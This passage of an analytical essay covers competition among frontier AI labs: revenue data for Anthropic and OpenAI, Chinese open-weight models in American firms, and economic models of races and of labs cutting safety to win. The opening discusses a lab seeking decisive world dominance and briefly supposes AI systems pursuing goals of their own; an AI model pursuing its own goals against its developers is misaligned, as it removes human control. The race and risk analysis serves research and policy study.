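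A lab with a large lead in research would still have to turn it into power over rivals. Weapons, factories and chip plants take years to build, and better software speeds up only some of that work. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Cyberattacks could work faster because programs are easy to copy, but rivals could disconnect their systems and restore them from backups.

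Labs also operate under governments, which can inspect their data centres, take them over or cut off their electricity. A decisive advantage would therefore be more likely to go to a state than to a company acting alone. In that case, the lag between the United States and China would matter more than the one between Anthropic and OpenAI.

The leader would also have to know that it was ahead, but labs cannot test each other's unreleased models. A lab that tried to dominate the world using what it believed was a four-month lead might discover that its rival's models were just as capable. The leader would need to control its own AI systems as well, because if they pursued goals of their own, being first would not give the lab dominance.

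I put little weight on any particular takeover story, but the objections do not make a chance at a permanent advantage worthless. A one-in-a-thousand chance of something worth $10 trillion has an expected value of $10 billion, more than the $4 billion from the four-month lead in the earlier example. So whether fast copying has made it less valuable to be first depends heavily on how likely a permanent advantage is, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

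### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026. The table gives revenue in billions of dollars. OpenAI's earlier figures are calculated from its third-quarter revenue and the growth rates reported by the technology journalist 孙 (2026) in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*.

| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
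| January to March 2026 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| April to June 2026 | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| July to September 2026 | 10.0 | 17.0 |

Anthropic's broader way of counting cloud sales is unlikely to account for the whole difference. If half of Anthropic's sales went through cloud companies that kept 30 percent, excluding their share would lower its third-quarter revenue by 15 percent, to $14.4 billion, still well above OpenAI's.

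OpenAI led the ECI for most of the quarter in which Anthropic overtook it in revenue, so Anthropic did not owe its sales to having the highest general score.

By autumn OpenAI was growing as fast as Anthropic. The Straits Times credits competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents. 孙 reports that OpenAI's revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter and made up about half the total, which means it rose from roughly $2.5 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic's growth slowed over the same period. Mowshowitz blames a period when its models worked less well in practice, including users' dislike of Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5.

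OpenAI's forecasts had been too optimistic. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that the company put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

### Businesses and consumers

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026, according to data from Ramp, a provider of corporate cards and expense software, cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Pejic cites a Menlo Ventures estimate that Anthropic receives 55 percent of business spending on model APIs, nearly double OpenAI's share. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in a high figure. The estimate also leaves out much of Google's business, because Google often bundles AI with its office software and cloud services.

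OpenAI has kept more of its early advantage among consumers. ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, had 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August, according to Sacra. A monthly count includes people who open an app only once a month, so ChatGPT's lead is larger than the gap between these figures. Pejic thinks the lead is shrinking dramatically, and Google can promote Gemini through its search engine, its Chrome browser and Android phones.

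But only about 8.5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, according to 孙. Consumer revenue was roughly $5 billion in the third quarter, or about $4 per weekly user. OpenAI has also started to sell advertising, which was bringing in $1 billion a year by the end of August.

### Prices and profits

The price of a fixed level of capability can fall very quickly. OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6 Astra on 4 September 2026 and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol on 30 September. 孙 reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Sol matched Astra on DeepSWE, a set of complex software tasks, at about a fifth of the cost per task. This is one benchmark, chosen by OpenAI, so it doesn't show that prices fall this fast for every kind of work.

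Labs still charge a premium for their most capable models. Sacra lists Anthropic's prices per million output tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) as $10 for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. By late November, the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the same list price, according to Parekh.

Price cuts have so far cost Anthropic much less than growing demand has brought in. Nolan reports that cheaper new versions and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so greater use and other changes must have added about $6 billion.

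The two labs' profits differ even more than their sales. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, about 3 percent of revenue, after a profit of $974 million in the second. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion, or 109 percent of revenue, down from 150 percent the quarter before. Both spend heavily on developing new models, so these losses do not show that either sells its current models below cost.

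Anthropic probably sells its models for well above what they cost to run. According to Sacra, it spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, including for research. Even if all of that had gone to serving customers, it would have been only 58 percent of revenue.

### Chinese models in American companies

American companies have turned to Chinese open-weight models for work where a frontier model would cost too much. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China published on 20 November, attributes this to the models' low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance. The committees found no competitive American open-weight model at the price and performance customers want.

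Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS reports that one handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers.

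A company can therefore use open models heavily without adding to their developers' revenue or appearing in estimates of market share. The volume can be large. Fireworks, an American company that runs models for other businesses, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice what OpenAI's API was processing at the end of March, though OpenAI's volume may have grown since then.

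The committee chairs compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American phone companies kept buying because it was cheap and worked. The chairs fear that removing the models would also take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). DoorDash estimates that its hardest case would take six months, which suggests that individual companies could move faster. Replacing a model still requires testing everything built around it, so the cost will rise as companies use these models more.

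### Are models becoming a commodity?

A commodity is a product that buyers regard as interchangeable, so sellers cannot charge much more than it costs to supply. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that models will become commodities if open ones remain good enough at a fraction of the price. One person who wrote to Axios thought some open models were already "as good without the price tag".

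This describes the market for routine work well. A company that wants to summarise support calls does not need a model that can do a day's programming, and cheaper models soon become good enough for the task. The frontier labs earn more from work that cheaper models cannot yet do reliably. As long as the labs keep adding such work, their business as a whole can avoid becoming a commodity even if each level of capability becomes one.

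A market can have only a few large sellers even if being first gives no lasting advantage. Three companies make most of the world's memory chips, even though the chips are nearly interchangeable, because new factories cost so much. Frontier AI may be concentrated for a similar reason. Parekh describes a two-company race between Anthropic and OpenAI, Pejic describes one between Anthropic and Google, and Benaich describes a race among all three. They disagree about who will stay in front, but all expect very few companies to be able to compete there.

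### Why equal scores bring unequal revenue

Buyers pay for finished work, which depends on the harness (the software that gives a model its tools, files and instructions) as well as the model. Benaich cites an experiment with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on 100 programming tasks. Changing the tools, context and feedback raised its success rate from 52.5 to 65.5 percent without altering the model. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their own selection of benchmarks. They credit Anthropic's products and note that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

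Labs whose models have the same average score can also differ in particular kinds of work. When two models cost the same, a small difference at the one job a big customer needs can decide which lab wins the contract.

The labs also have different customers. According to PitchBook (2026), businesses account for 80 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue. Sacra counts about 11,900 Anthropic customers that each paid at least $100,000 over the year to September. Together they paid $26.1 billion, an average of $2.2 million each. A ChatGPT user may pay nothing for an equally capable model. Large customers can switch providers, and Anthropic's five largest account for about a quarter of its revenue.

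Distribution also matters. Anthropic sells through several cloud companies, so businesses can buy Claude from a supplier they already use. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's contract with Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had held it back from doing the same. Now that OpenAI is free of that contract, she expects sales through other clouds to give the company a strong boost in 2027.

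## Do evenly matched rivals race harder?

In most economic models of races, rivals put in the most effort when they are level, because a firm that is far behind gives up and the leader can then ease off. Effort here means the money, staff and computing power a lab puts into getting ahead, separate from its decisions about safety. Data on British industry fit the models' prediction, but laboratory experiments support only part of it. The prediction assumes that the winner gets something the loser doesn't. When rivals can copy every advance almost at once, firms have little reason to hurry, even if they are level.

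### The simplest contest

Suppose two players compete for a prize V, and each player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Player 1 puts in effort x1 at a cost of c1 per unit, and player 2 puts in x2 at a cost of c2 per unit. Player 1's expected profit is

V·x1 / (x1 + x2) − c1·x1.

Player 1 adds effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly what the unit costs, which happens when V·x2 / (x1 + x2)² = c1. For player 2, the condition is V·x1 / (x1 + x2)² = c2. Adding the two conditions gives a total effort of V / (c1 + c2). Dividing one by the other gives x2/x1 = c1/c2, so a player with a third of its rival's cost puts in three times the effort. Together these give

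x1 = V·c2 / (c1 + c2)².

The table shows three cases with a prize of 100.

| Cost per unit (player 1, player 2) | Effort (player 1, player 2) | Total effort | Total money spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 25, 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 1, 3 | 18.75, 6.25 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.5, 1.5 | 37.5, 12.5 | 50 | 37.5 |

When player 2's cost rises from 1 to 3, total effort halves. Player 2 gets less effort for its money, and player 1 reduces its effort because its rival is less of a threat. Player 1 still wins 75 percent of the time.

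But part of that fall occurs because player 2's cost has risen. In the last row the players are just as unequal, but their average cost is 1, as in the first row, and total effort is back to 50. Inequality alone reduces the money spent in this contest and leaves total effort unchanged.

The effect on total effort therefore depends on how the two labs become level. If the follower's cost falls from 3 to 1, perhaps because it can copy the leader's methods, total effort doubles. If the leader's cost instead rises from 1 to 3, total effort falls by a third, to 16.7.

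### When a small lead ends the race

In the simple contest, both players choose their effort once. In a patent race, firms compete over time to make a discovery first, and each can respond to the other's progress. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues analysed when such a race stays competitive and when one firm ends up racing alone.

In the first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with the time it has spent on research, and both firms learn at the same speed. The patent is valuable enough to make research profitable for one firm, but not for two competing firms. A firm that starts even a day early therefore faces no competition.

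Late in the race, the leader is the first to gain enough experience to break even with its rival still competing, and from then on it will never quit. The follower would still be losing money at that point and would have to drop out. It can foresee this, so it does better to drop out at the beginning. It quits even though it might have made the discovery first by luck, because it can never become the favourite.

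Followers stay in the race when they can leapfrog, Fudenberg and colleagues' term for overtaking the leader. Leapfrogging can happen if research has several stages and the follower is lucky enough to finish one first. It can also happen if firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, so that a follower can catch up before the leader reacts.

In their model of delayed information, a firm can advance zero, one or two steps each period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. The table shows an example in which the prize is 100, one step costs 8, two steps cost 20, and the leader has three steps to go.

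| Follower's position | Leader's choice | Follower's choice | Expected spending this period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Two steps | Two steps | 40 |
| One step behind | Two steps with probability 33%, otherwise one | Quits with probability 90%, otherwise two steps | 14 |
| Two steps behind | One step | Quits | 8 |

Two evenly matched firms finish the race in two periods and spend a total of 80. If one firm is two steps behind, it quits, and the leader finishes in three periods and spends 24. The even race therefore takes more than three times the spending but ends only one period sooner.

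The race becomes less competitive when firms learn about each other's progress with less delay. If the delay is halved, a follower competes only when it is no more than half a step behind. As the delay shrinks towards zero, any lead drives the follower out.

Other models give less extreme results. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers treated progress as partly a matter of luck. In their main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage race, where both firms step up their research if the follower catches up.

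### Innovating to escape competition

Patent races end when one firm wins, but many firms sell products while they develop the next ones. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, therefore modelled an industry in which two firms keep innovating and are either level or one step apart. A firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profit after an innovation and its profit now. Two level firms that compete hard on price earn almost nothing, so each gains a lot by moving ahead. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect.

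A laggard that catches up only draws level with its rival, and tough competition makes being level worth little. Competition therefore makes level firms try harder to get ahead and laggards try less to catch up. The leader makes no effort in this model, because if it innovated again, the laggard would automatically learn the leader's previous technology and stay one step behind.

Let m be the leader's profit and d the share of it that a level firm gains by moving ahead. If level firms compete all their profit away, d is 1, and if they collude fully, it is 0.5. Let h be the rate at which a laggard catches up without any research, just by copying. If a firm that innovates at rate n pays n²/2, and future profits count as much as present ones, a level firm's effort E and a laggard's effort B are

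E = √(h² + 2dm) − h

B = √(h² + E² + 2m) − h − E.

With m = 0.5 and h = 0.1, moving from full collusion to full competition raises the effort of a firm level with its rival from 0.61 to 0.90 and lowers a laggard's from 0.46 to 0.35.

### Evidence from industry and the laboratory

Aghion and colleagues tested their model on data on 311 firms in 17 British industries from 1973 to 1994. They counted patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited, and took lower average profit margins to mean stronger competition. Patenting was highest where margins were about 5 percent and lower where competition was either weaker or stronger, so a graph of patenting against competition is an inverted U.

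To test the effect of closeness, they measured how far firms' productivity fell below that of the most productive firm in their industry. Firms in industries with below-median gaps patented more at every level of competition, and competition had a larger effect on patenting in those industries.

They also used privatisations, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority to check that competition affected patenting, and not just the other way round. They had no similar check for the effect of firms being closely matched, so something else, such as a technology that is easy to learn, might both keep firms level and help them innovate.

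The gap between firms was also larger in more competitive industries, as the model predicts. Evenly matched firms work hard to get ahead of each other, and whichever falls behind then has less reason to catch up. If AI labs behave the same way, being evenly matched may make them compete harder, which would tend to open a gap between them.

Later studies disagree about the inverted U. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, cite support for it from France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and South Africa. But a study of Spanish data found that competition increased innovation, and a study of American data found that competition reduced it, possibly because American firms are less evenly matched than British ones. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well, though Griffith co-wrote the original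 paper.

Natural experiments don't settle the matter either. One review reports that innovation rose substantially after the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T. But in a study of American cartels, firms innovated more while colluding than after prosecutors stopped them, possibly because collusion gave them more money for research.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired people randomly and anonymously and varied who started ahead and how far they had to go. Average effort was highest when the two players were tied.

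An earlier experiment, also called *Racing with uncertainty*, tested the Harris and Vickers model directly and found only limited support for it. Investment mostly did not vary with the gap between players in the way the model predicted. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more near the end, but players in general invested more as they progressed.

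The evidence that rivals try harder when they are tied is therefore better than the evidence that they give up when they fall behind. Paid volunteers in experiments may carry on in a hopeless race because they enjoy competing or have nothing else to do, but the managers of an AI lab may also be reluctant to quit.

### Launching too early

Fear of coming second can also affect when a player launches a technology. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, David Tan considers two identical players who can each deploy an artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all human intellectual work. The first to deploy it pays a cost I. With probability p the system is safe and produces a value V, of which the other player gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

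Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D.

The expected loss from the disaster, (1 − p)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. As long as S is below one half, leading is better than following once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)p). But leading has a positive expected payoff only once V exceeds (I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − S)p). When the first threshold is below the second, Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", because a player there deploys a system even though it expects to lose by doing so.

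For example, suppose p is 0.8, I is 10, D is 100 and the winner takes everything. The suicide region then covers values of V from 12.5 to 37.5. If V is 25, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20, so each player would rather lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Making the disaster twice as bad, with D at 200, widens the region to between 12.5 and 62.5.

A player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's will deploy even sooner. If it gives its own system a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's a 0.75 chance, its lower threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25, because letting the rival go first would now make a disaster more likely.

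Sharing the prize has the opposite effect. If the loser gets 40 percent of the value, the two thresholds meet at 62.5 and the suicide region disappears. A penalty imposed only on the player who deploys also delays deployment, because it does not cancel out.

These results depend on the strong assumption that a player that doesn't deploy becomes the follower to a rival that is certain to deploy, with the same chance of disaster. Suppose the rival also holds back with probability q, in which case both get nothing and lose nothing. With S at zero, deploying is then better only if pV − I is greater than q(1 − p)D. The size of the disaster, D, matters again because waiting can now prevent it. In the example with V at 25, deploying is better only if 10 is greater than 20q, so a player does better to wait if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to wait too.

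The assumption also holds only if the players are close. Tan accepts that a leader has no need to hurry if it can verify that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. His thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment, so they do not show when it is best to deploy.

### Do AI labs fit these models?

AI labs that fell behind have kept training new models, whereas in the simplest patent-race model even a small lead drives rivals out of the race. The labs had good reason to continue, because new methods such as reasoning gave them repeated chances to overtake, and first place on the ECI has often changed hands. This pattern fits patent-race models that allow leapfrogging much better.

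Coming second in AI also pays far better than coming second in a patent race. A follower with revenue like OpenAI's can keep investing even if it doubts that it will ever lead. Tan's assumption that the winner takes nearly everything doesn't describe the present market, though it may suit a future system that gives its owner lasting power.

There are also more than two labs. In the simple contest, n equal labs with a unit cost of 1 put in a total effort of V(n − 1)/n, where V is the prize. With a prize of 100, adding a third equal lab raises total effort from 50 to 66.7, though each lab's effort falls from 25 to 22.2. Even if one rival drops far behind, the leader can't ease off much while another is level with it.

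Secrecy probably keeps labs racing too. They can't test each other's unreleased models, so a follower may hope to catch up unnoticed, and a leader can't be sure it is safe to slow down. *Preemption Games with Private Information* notes that progress in such races is normally hidden and random, and that earlier game-theory models neglected this.

Slow information has a similar effect when the race itself is dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at a fixed speed and choose only when to stop. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both stop by the time the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit. If this information arrives slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops.

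Investors may give labs another reason to stay near the front. If they fund only labs that look like contenders, a lab that falls behind loses capital as well as customers. OpenAI was able to raise money despite heavy losses, but investors may have been paying more for its customers and growth than for how its models ranked.

There are hints that some trailing labs are discouraged. SpaceX may have rented computing capacity to Anthropic because it decided that its own lab, xAI, was unlikely to win, or simply because renting paid well. Google also rents capacity to Anthropic, and it has clearly not given up.

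It is hard to tell how much of the labs' effort is due to how close their capabilities are. OpenAI and Anthropic have sped up their releases as they have become more evenly matched. But demand for AI has also grown enormously, and AI has made their research faster, so a single lab with no rivals would probably have sped up too.

### When nobody can hold a lead

Copying has two opposite effects on the pace of innovation. It brings firms level more often, which encourages them to compete, but it also shortens the time an innovator can profit. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) uses an earlier model with no limit on the gap between firms. In that model, a little copying almost always speeds up growth, but growth falls to zero as copying becomes ever easier.

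The formulas for E and B show the same pattern. The table assumes full competition and a leader's profit of 0.5. The last column gives the average number of steps the best technology advances per period.

| Copying rate h | Effort of a level firm | Effort of a laggard | Share of time level | Pace of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 17% | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 20% | 0.36 |
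| 1 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 56% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 99% | 0.10 |

With fast copying, the firms are level 99 percent of the time, but each puts in only a twentieth as much effort as a level firm does when copying is impossible. Two labs could therefore have equal scores for years without racing hard. The length of a period in this model is arbitrary, so we can't use the table to judge whether a four-month lag between AI labs is short enough to reduce their effort.

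Real labs would not stop innovating altogether. They also improve their models to attract new customers and cut costs, which is profitable even if rivals soon do the same. They need their own researchers to understand and reproduce others' work, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. The leader in the table never innovates, but an AI lab can release another model before its rivals have copied the last one.

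Effort in the simple contest is proportional to the prize, so it falls when a lead earns extra profit for a shorter time. If a lead is worth $1 billion a month, two equal labs each spend $3 billion when the lead lasts a year and $1 billion when it lasts four months. But if the winner also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a permanent advantage worth $10 trillion, each lab would spend $3.5 billion even with a four-month lead. If labs believe such a prize exists, fast copying of their current products may do little to reduce their effort.

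## Do evenly matched rivals take more risks with safety?

In the best-known model of a dangerous AI race, closer rivals give up more safety, and two exactly level teams take no precautions. In later models where luck affects who wins, close races are much safer, and a rival that is behind but could still win is sometimes more dangerous than one that is level. Experiments offer weak evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind, but have not properly tested whether being level has the same effect.

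A lab can race harder without becoming less careful, or skip safety tests without spending more on its models.

### How large a lead does a careful leader need?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its system first. That system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

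A team receives 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It then expects a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Undercutting the leader therefore pays if

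s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the second team has no reason to undercut it. That level is Δ/e, capped at 1.

When e is 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of only 0.2 and an 80 percent chance. If the leader in the closer race chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Its expected payoff would be almost 0.5, compared with 0.3 for staying behind, so it would cut its precautions to win.

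A given lead produces more safety when enmity (e) is lower. For example, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.5 if e is 0.2, and complete safety if e is 0.1 or less. But when two teams are exactly level, any enmity drives safety to zero, because each team can turn a tie into certain victory by being slightly less careful than the other, and they keep undercutting each other until no precautions remain.

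### Smaller differences and more teams

To calculate an average risk, Armstrong and colleagues give each team a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is small, the teams tend to be close. With n teams, the leader's average lead over the second team is µ/(n + 1). If µ is no larger than e, the average probability of disaster is

1 − µ / (e(n + 1)).

If µ is larger than e, some leaders are far enough ahead to be completely safe, and the formula gains a term:

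1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)µ^n).

The table shows the result when e is 0.5.

| Spread of capabilities (µ) | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| 2 | 23% | 32% | 45% |

Narrowing the spread from 2 to 0.5 nearly triples the risk for two teams. Extra teams raise the risk because the top two of five are usually closer together than two teams on their own. Only the gap between first and second place matters here, so a team that is certain to stay third adds no risk.

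These percentages are not forecasts. They assume, among other things, that a team without precautions always causes a disaster.

### What rivals know about each other

The results change if each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x then chooses a safety level of x / (e(n − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e at 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.6, and one with a capability of 0.3 chooses 0.2. Weak teams take more risks because they probably face a stronger rival and seldom win, so they lose little by making their own victories more dangerous.

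In this model, when capabilities are public, the danger comes from teams that know they are close, but when capabilities are private, it comes from teams that think they are probably behind.

Secrecy can make a race safer or more dangerous. With two teams, e at 0.5 and µ at 1, the risk of disaster is 56 percent if capabilities are private and 42 percent if they are public. With e at 1 and µ at 3, it is 15 percent if private and 30 percent if public. In both examples, the risk is zero if the teams do not know their own capabilities, because no team can tell whether cutting safety would help it win.

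AI labs are somewhere in between, because they can compare their released models but not their unreleased ones.

### When luck helps decide the winner

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. They model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology such as advanced AI. If one state's score is d points higher, it wins with probability

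1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

The number m measures the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state with a score lead of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time if m is 5 and 73 percent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one, in which the state with the higher score always wins.

When two states are exactly level and know it, the model's equations give each a safety level of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. With e at 0.5, each state chooses 0.2 if m is 20, 0.4 if m is 10, and complete safety if m is 4 or less. Cutting safety in a race decided largely by luck makes disaster more likely but barely improves a state's chance of winning.

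The next table gives the probability of disaster for different leads in capability, with e still at 0.5 and capabilities public.

| Decisiveness (m) | Level | Leader ahead by 0.1 | Leader ahead by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 19% | 6% |
| 10 | 60% | 58% | 29% |
| 20 | 80% | 75% | 34% |
| Unlimited (no luck) | 100% | 80% | 20% |

In every row, the risk is higher when the rivals are closer, but a lead of 0.1 makes little difference unless the race is very decisive. Luck also reduces the risk most when rivals are level. But when the leader is 0.4 ahead, a race with m at 10 is more dangerous than one without luck, because the laggard wins about a fifth of the time and chooses a safety level of about 0.5, compared with the leader's 0.77.

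Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when a field is new and researchers don't know which ideas will work, and high when a technology builds on an existing one. By that reasoning, a race to scale up a known method of training AI is more dangerous than a race to discover a new one.

Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. States that learn they are far apart can compete less hard, but closely matched states also learn how close they are. In an example with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities spread between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

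The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, and when it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure might have prevented the race, but they chose this case to illustrate their model, not to test it.

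The model so far assumes that only the winner's precautions matter. But a lab that finishes second may also run dangerous experiments or release a dangerous model. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own capability, each side invests up to 45 percent less in safety than it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. This is because part of the benefit of a lab's caution now comes when its rival wins, and the lab cares little for that outcome.

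### Laggards that gamble

A rival that is behind can be more dangerous than an evenly matched one if catching up also teaches it how to use a technology safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge of a technology grows over time, partly by chance. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster for both.

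A simplified calculation shows when a laggard will gamble. Suppose it will lose if it waits, while deploying gives it a 20 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of disaster and a 70 percent chance of losing anyway. If a win is worth 0, a loss −e and a disaster −1, deploying is the better choice when 0.3e is greater than 0.1. The laggard therefore gambles only if e is above one third, meaning that losing is more than a third as bad as a disaster.

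A laggard that catches up can deploy an equally powerful system with less danger, perhaps a 1 percent chance of disaster instead of 10. If enmity is high, the laggard would have deployed even at the higher risk, so catching up can make the race safer. If enmity is lower, the laggard would otherwise have waited, and catching up gives it a reason to deploy.

In the full model, Stafford and colleagues find that a gap is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard's older technology gives it a decent chance of winning. When enmity or that chance is lower, a tie is usually more dangerous. When enmity is very low, both states wait until the technology is completely safe. These results hold for certain ranges of the other risks and of the speed of progress. They also compare the least dangerous equilibria, so competition between real rivals might be more dangerous.

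In a race between three states, having two leaders and one laggard can be safer than having a three-way tie or a single leader, when both enmity and the laggard's chances of winning are at intermediate levels.

A lab that catches up by copying may not gain the safety that Stafford and colleagues associate with catching up. Distillation gives the lab some of a rival's capability, but the lab may learn little about how the rival tested or controlled its model. If so, it matches the rival's capability but understands the risks less well. Labs that catch up through their own research are more likely to fit Stafford and colleagues' model.

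Making the technology only slightly safer can also increase the overall danger by tempting states to use it too early. In an example with enmity of 0.3, where one state starts ahead, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. If the risk is above about 20 percent, they hold back, and the overall danger is lower.

The same thing can happen in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If a system built without precautions caused a disaster half the time instead of always, the second team would have less to fear from skipping precautions. When e is 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead would then have to cut its safety level from 0.8 to 0.4 to go fast enough to stay ahead, and the risk of disaster would rise from 20 to 30 percent.

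### Dividing resources among more firms

Convergence can bring more firms to the frontier as well as make the existing ones more equal. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how firms racing to build artificial general intelligence divide their resources between speed and safety. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed, which makes a disaster more likely if one of the firms succeeds.

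An example shows how this can happen. Suppose each firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, and the chance that its system works is proportional to its own spending on safety. Losers get nothing. In the table, the firms split a pool of 90 equally.

| Number of firms | Each firm's spending on speed | Each firm's spending on safety | Total spending on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
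| 2 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 12 | 18 | 36 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 40 |

The winner's spending on safety falls from 30 to 10 as the number of firms rises from two to five. Most of this fall is because each firm has a smaller budget and has to do its own safety work. Sharing safety research would avoid some of the loss. The AI industry's resources also aren't fixed, since a new lab usually brings in new money.

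Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Tan's players in the previous section do the same when they deploy a dangerous system to stop a rival from deploying one first. More resources per firm always bring artificial general intelligence sooner, but their effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical market size.

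The effect of adding competitors is different in other models. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. They all choose the same level of activity, even if some value the prize more. The danger rises when a second competitor joins the first, but adding more players after that makes them less reckless.

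Armstrong and colleagues also find cases in which extra teams lower the risk. With private capabilities, e at 0.5 and µ at 6, the risk is 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Adding labs at the frontier therefore does not necessarily increase the danger. The effect depends on what the labs know about each other and whether the newcomers bring their own resources.

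### What counts as a large lead for an AI lab?

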